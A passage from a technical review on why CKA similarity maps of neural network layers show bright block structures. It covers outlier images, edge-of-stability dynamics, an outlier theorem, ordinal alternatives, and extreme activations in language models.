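where $\boldsymbol\beta$ holds the correct weights for the ordinary features and $m$ is the average squared size of the strong feature over all inputs. The curvature of the loss in the directions of $\mathbf{b}_o$ is $mc^2$. As $c$ grows to fit the ordinary features, the loss becomes more sensitive to how the network uses the strong one. A few inputs can determine this curvature because $m$ equals $p$ times the squared size of the feature where it occurs. They can dominate a layer's variance for much the same reason.

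With step size $\eta$, each update multiplies a small displacement along a direction of curvature $\kappa$ by $1-\eta\kappa$. Once $\kappa$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the displacement changes sign and grows at every step. The network then predicts "plane" too often for sky images at one step and too rarely at the next. As the losses grow, the group for which using the sky feature increases the loss produces the larger gradient, which pushes the network to rely less on sky. Researchers call training near this threshold the edge of stability.

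To test the account, Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a solid sky-colored image through the ResNet-18 at successive points in training. The image's feature vector lengthened rapidly at first. The network's prediction then swung between plane and other classes, and the vector slowly shortened. Red, green, white and black images gave similar results. In another convolutional network, VGG-11, the vectors shortened less. When they trained VGG-11 with a learning rate low enough to prevent the swings, the vectors kept lengthening.

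This looks a lot like the growth of dominant images in a block. Both processes begin early and involve small groups of images that often share a background color, and the influential groups change during training. But the connection is a conjecture, because neither Rosenfeld and Risteski nor Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), who build on their study in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, cite the work on blocks.

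The explanation based on opposing signals also has gaps. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that responses to several colors, including green, grew in the same way in one network, whereas each ResNet-164 in the block experiments responded strongly to only one color. Opposing signals also appear in small fully connected networks, so they can't by themselves explain why blocks need a network that is large for its data. The sky-colored image's features shrink later in training, whereas the blocks last to the end.

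The 2026 experiments suggest that outliers can have this much influence when they share a direction. Kwag and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and added 50 artificial outliers to the training set. The outliers dominated the direction of greatest curvature when the researchers displaced them along a shared axis, but their influence fell by an order of magnitude when they were displaced equally far in random directions. A dominant first PC also depends on a shared direction.

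However, the effect may not carry over to the networks with blocks. On small ImageNet pictures, networks at the edge of stability learned the outliers faster with two or three classes, but not with five or ten. In a small ResNet, mislabeled images had more influence than displaced images.

A direct test of the conjecture would track the loss on training images that strongly activate a block's layers. If opposing signals cause the block, these images should include groups with conflicting labels whose losses swing in opposite directions. A lower learning rate should also make the block stronger, because it lets the features behind these signals keep growing.

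## Evidence from later theory and tests on what similarity scores measure

Nguyen and colleagues showed that a few images can produce a block in particular networks. Davari et al., who cite that result in a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, worked out how much a few inputs can influence CKA in general. They prove what happens to the score when some inputs move and the rest stay in place.

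### A theorem on outliers

Start with one layer's representation $X$, subtract each neuron's average, and make a copy. In the copy, leave a share $\rho$ of the inputs in place and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. Distances within each of the two groups stay the same. As $c$ grows without limit, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

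Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_S$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay in place, and $\overline{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}$ is the average squared length over all inputs, both measured in the original. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components of $X$. The participation ratio $D$ estimates how many directions the variance occupies. It equals 1 if one direction holds all the variance and $k$ if $k$ directions share it equally.

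The product of the first two factors is the share of the original variance that comes from the gap between the two groups' averages. When $c$ is very large, the copy's first PC only separates the groups, so the score depends on how much of the original variance that separation explains. The score is the same whichever group moves. The factor $\sqrt{D}$ appears because CKA normalizes by squared variances, which have a smaller sum when the variance is spread across more directions.

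For a single outlier among $n$ inputs, the first factor is $1/(n-1)$. With 10,000 images, an image of typical length and a participation ratio of 100, the limit is about 0.001. Two representations that agree on 9,999 images can therefore have a similarity score close to zero. However, this requires moving the remaining image very far. To add as much variance as all the images had before, it must lie about 100 typical lengths away, whereas a group of 200 images must lie only about seven typical lengths away.

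Davari et al. tested this on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and shifted one class in a direction that left the classes just as separable. CKA between the original and shifted activations quickly fell to nearly zero, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Changing the kernel does not reliably fix the problem. In an artificial example with two clouds of points, they used CKA with a radial basis function kernel, and moving one cloud still pushed the score below 0.2, except at a very narrow kernel width that picks up only local relationships.

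The theorem describes outliers that lower a similarity score, as happens between training runs. In the earlier example, white backgrounds dominate one run and blue backgrounds dominate another, and each group makes up 2% of the images. The theorem gives the same score for this example, 0.0004.

Between layers of the same network, shared outliers raise the similarity score instead. The theorem does not cover this case because it holds one of the two representations fixed, but the result follows from the formula for dominant first principal components.

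### Similarity maps made to order

Davari et al. also trained networks to produce similarity maps that the researchers chose. One term in the training loss kept the network's outputs close to those of the original network, and another penalized differences between the network's similarity map and the target map. They reduced the weight of the map term whenever validation accuracy dropped by more than a set amount.

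With this method, they produced maps for the nine-layer network that resembled shapes such as a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They then used the map of a standard-width network as the target for ResNet-34s two, four and five times as wide. The structures typical of wide networks disappeared. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new maps also resembled the standard-width network's map on tissue scans, which were not used in the training.

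This fits the finding that principal component regularization removes blocks without reducing accuracy. It also means the bright squares are poor evidence of how well a network performs. However, Davari and coauthors did not look for dominant images in the wide ResNets, so they didn't show that retraining removed the same kind of block that Nguyen and colleagues explained.

A plot of the last hidden layer suggests how retraining can change a similarity map. In the nine-layer network trained to make all its layers look similar, a subset of images from a single class had moved far away from everything else. The loss had no term for this separation. Moving a few images far out in a shared direction seems to be an easy way to get high CKA scores, and ordinary training of large networks produces something similar.

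### Artifact or real property

One could conclude that a block is an artifact of CKA, reflecting how the measure weights its inputs more than the network itself. CKA can give a score near 1 to two layers even if their representations have little in common except on a few images. The score can also change when a representation shifts in a way that has no effect on the network's output, because a shift at right angles to the next layer's weights, however large, doesn't change what that layer computes.

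The other view is that the block is a real property of the network, though the measure exaggerates it. The large activations are visible without any similarity score, and the removal test worked under every kernel that showed a block. Even the retraining experiments partly support this view, because changing the map required changing the weights, and where the researchers plotted the activations, the points had moved.

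The second view has better support, but the property belongs to a small group of images, so it is a mistake to treat a bright square in a CKA heatmap as evidence about typical images. The evidence that layers inside a block add little to classification comes from linear probes and from deleting layers, so it doesn't depend on CKA.

Davari et al. likewise write that "It is not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA," and add that some of the shifts they study may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded pretrained models. Block structure shows that large shifts can also arise in ordinary, well-documented training.

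### Comparing only the order of distances

If very large distances cause the problem, one remedy is to ignore their size. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) does this with a triplet index. Each triplet consists of an anchor image and two others, and two representations agree on it if the same image is closer to the anchor in both. The index is the share of all triplets on which they agree. It is 1 for identical representations and, if ties are rare, about 0.5 for unrelated ones, regardless of the number of images or neurons.

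Moving an image can only affect triplets that contain it, which limits the damage. If 20 of 1,000 points move, the share of triplets made up entirely of unmoved points is

$$\frac{980\times979\times978}{1000\times999\times998}\approx0.941.$$

The index can therefore change by at most about 0.06, however far the points go.

Soares and colleagues tested how moving a few points affects CKA and the triplet index, using 1,000 artificial points and a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They moved 2% of the points in random directions, by increasing distances, and compared each result with the original. CKA eventually fell to nearly zero, while the triplet index stayed near its lower bound on the artificial points and was similarly stable on the images.

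In this test, the outliers appear in only one of the two representations, which resembles a comparison between training runs. The same counting works for outliers that two layers in a block share. If 20 of 1,000 images dominate both layers and the layers arrange the other 980 in unrelated ways, the index is at most about $0.941\times0.5+0.059$, or 0.53, barely above chance. Linear CKA could still be close to 1.

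This protection weakens as the share of dominant images grows. In the batch from the wide ResNet-38, 11% of the images are dominant, so about 30% of triplets contain at least one of them and the index could change by up to 0.30.

Ignoring magnitudes also loses information. Soares and colleagues give the example of four points on a line, at 0, 1, $D$ and $D+2$, with $D$ very large. Moving the last point to $D+1$ halves the size of its cluster, yet the triplet index remains 1. Their other index, which compares distances between separate pairs of points, drops to one third. The triplet index is also insensitive to stretching a gap that is already wide. If the dominant images moved from 100 units away to 1,000, almost no triplet would change its order, so someone using only this index could miss the large activations.

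The researchers defend the choice by noting that the number of order constraints grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of points. Under suitable conditions, the order of distances among infinitely many points fixes their arrangement up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. With a finite test set, however, agreement on order is weaker than agreement on geometry. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank similarity criteria by strength and prove, for a simplified model, that two learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of distances while their geometries differ. An order-based score is therefore best used alongside CKA, and disagreement between the two scores can reveal outliers.

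### How to check a similarity map

The following checks combine published tests with a few additions.

1. Compute the share of variance that the first PC explains in each layer, and plot the inputs' projections on it. As in the 2022 paper, look for a large share and a small, separate group of extreme projections.
2. Recompute the map without the inputs that have the largest projections, starting with 1% and then 10%. This is the removal test from the same paper. When comparing two training runs, remove the dominant inputs of both runs, which is an extension of that test.
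3. Remove the same number of inputs at random, and then the inputs that dominate in a different run. Both controls are additions.
4. Compute a second score that limits the influence of outliers. Davari et al. recommend using several measures, and the bound from Soares and colleagues makes the triplet index a reasonable choice when outliers are rare.
5. Before calling layers redundant, train linear probes on them or delete them and measure the accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their first paper on blocks.

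If the square disappears in step 2 but remains under both controls in step 3, it reflects a few specific inputs. If it remains in step 2 and the triplet index is also high, the layers probably arrange most inputs in similar ways. They may still function differently, since a small change in the activations can matter for the output.

### Extreme activations in language models

Nguyen and colleagues studied only image classifiers. Other researchers have since found bright squares on the similarity maps of large language models and used them as a guide for shrinking the models. In *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) computed CKA maps for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The middle layers formed squares, while the first two layers and the last were less similar to the rest. They concluded that the middle layers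 were redundant and merged them in groups, but did not merge the outer layers.

This method uses cosine similarity, not CKA, to decide individual merges. A group grows as long as the merged model's final activations stay similar to the original's. Removing 35% of Vicuna-7B this way lowered its average accuracy on seven reasoning tests from 65.9% to 56.3%, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. Because CKA wasn't used to choose the individual merges, their success is only indirect evidence that the squares show redundancy.

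In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen language models. They emphasize that 3.6 to 15.9 times as many of these pairs are non-adjacent as adjacent, but a deep network has far more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, all 325 pairs pass the threshold, so it doesn't distinguish among them. Their method groups layers by cosine similarity by default and falls back on CKA for four of the models. When they halved the depth of Qwen2.5-7B, grouping by cosine similarity gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 35.0, compared with 48.9 for CKA.

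These maps might have the same weakness as those of image classifiers, because language models also produce extreme activations. But a dominant image is a whole input, whereas the extreme values in a language model may belong to a token (one of the word fragments that make up a text) or a channel (one coordinate of every activation vector). *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes channels that are extreme for most inputs from "massive activations", which occur only at specific tokens.

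Extreme tokens are the closest parallel to dominant images. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) arranged a single text's activations in a matrix with one row per token. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's row and $R$ the sum of the other rows' squared lengths. They proved a bound implying that one direction holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the matrix's total squared size. If a text has 100 tokens and the first token's row is 100 times as long as each of the others, that share is at least 99%. In the six models they plotted, the length of the first token's row jumped by factors of 1,000 to 10,000.

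In LLaMA3 8B, they also removed the first layer's feedforward contribution to the first token, which kept that token's vector length within a factor of two of the others. The entropy of the middle layers, which measures the variety of directions, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the extreme token causes the dominant direction, but the experiment measured entropy, not CKA.

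Successive layers also share the outlier, as a block requires. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations arise in one layer and that shortcut connections carry them forward. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activations keep nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers and across different texts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) connects large activations with low dimensionality across several models. One or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in models whose middle layers had very large activations, while hundreds were needed in models whose activations grew gradually.

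Whether an extreme token can raise the scores in a CKA map depends on what each row of the activation matrix represents. If each row is a token, the first token is an outlier in every layer. Usama and Jung instead average all the tokens of a text into one row. A first token that looks the same in every text then adds the same offset to every row, and CKA removes that offset by centering the data. Cosine similarity doesn't center the data, so the offset remains. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that averaged activations had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words until he left out the first token. The extreme-token explanation therefore doesn't directly apply to every published map.

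In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) recomputed CKA without extreme activations. They were studying distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". They compared every layer of the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with every layer of the teacher, Qwen3-4B, using one row per token. Before any distillation, scores between the middle layers averaged 0.98, although the student solved about 24% of a set of math problems and the teacher 83%. They then removed the 1% of channels with the largest average activations, 20 in the student and 25 in the teacher. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, and the researchers concluded that a few channels dominate the raw score.

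This is the nearest equivalent to the removal test, but it compares two models and removes channels instead of inputs. Like dominant images, the extreme channels distort the score but do not seem to be just noise. When Yang and colleagues left them out of the training signal, the accuracy of one version of the student fell from 55.6% to 45.3%, though each figure comes from a single run.

The link between blocks in image classifiers and squares in language models is still an analogy. One could test it directly by recomputing the maps used for layer merging three times, leaving out a different thing each time: the first token, the most extreme channels, or the most extreme texts. If the squares fade, one could then check whether the method still picks the same layers and whether the smaller model gets better or worse.
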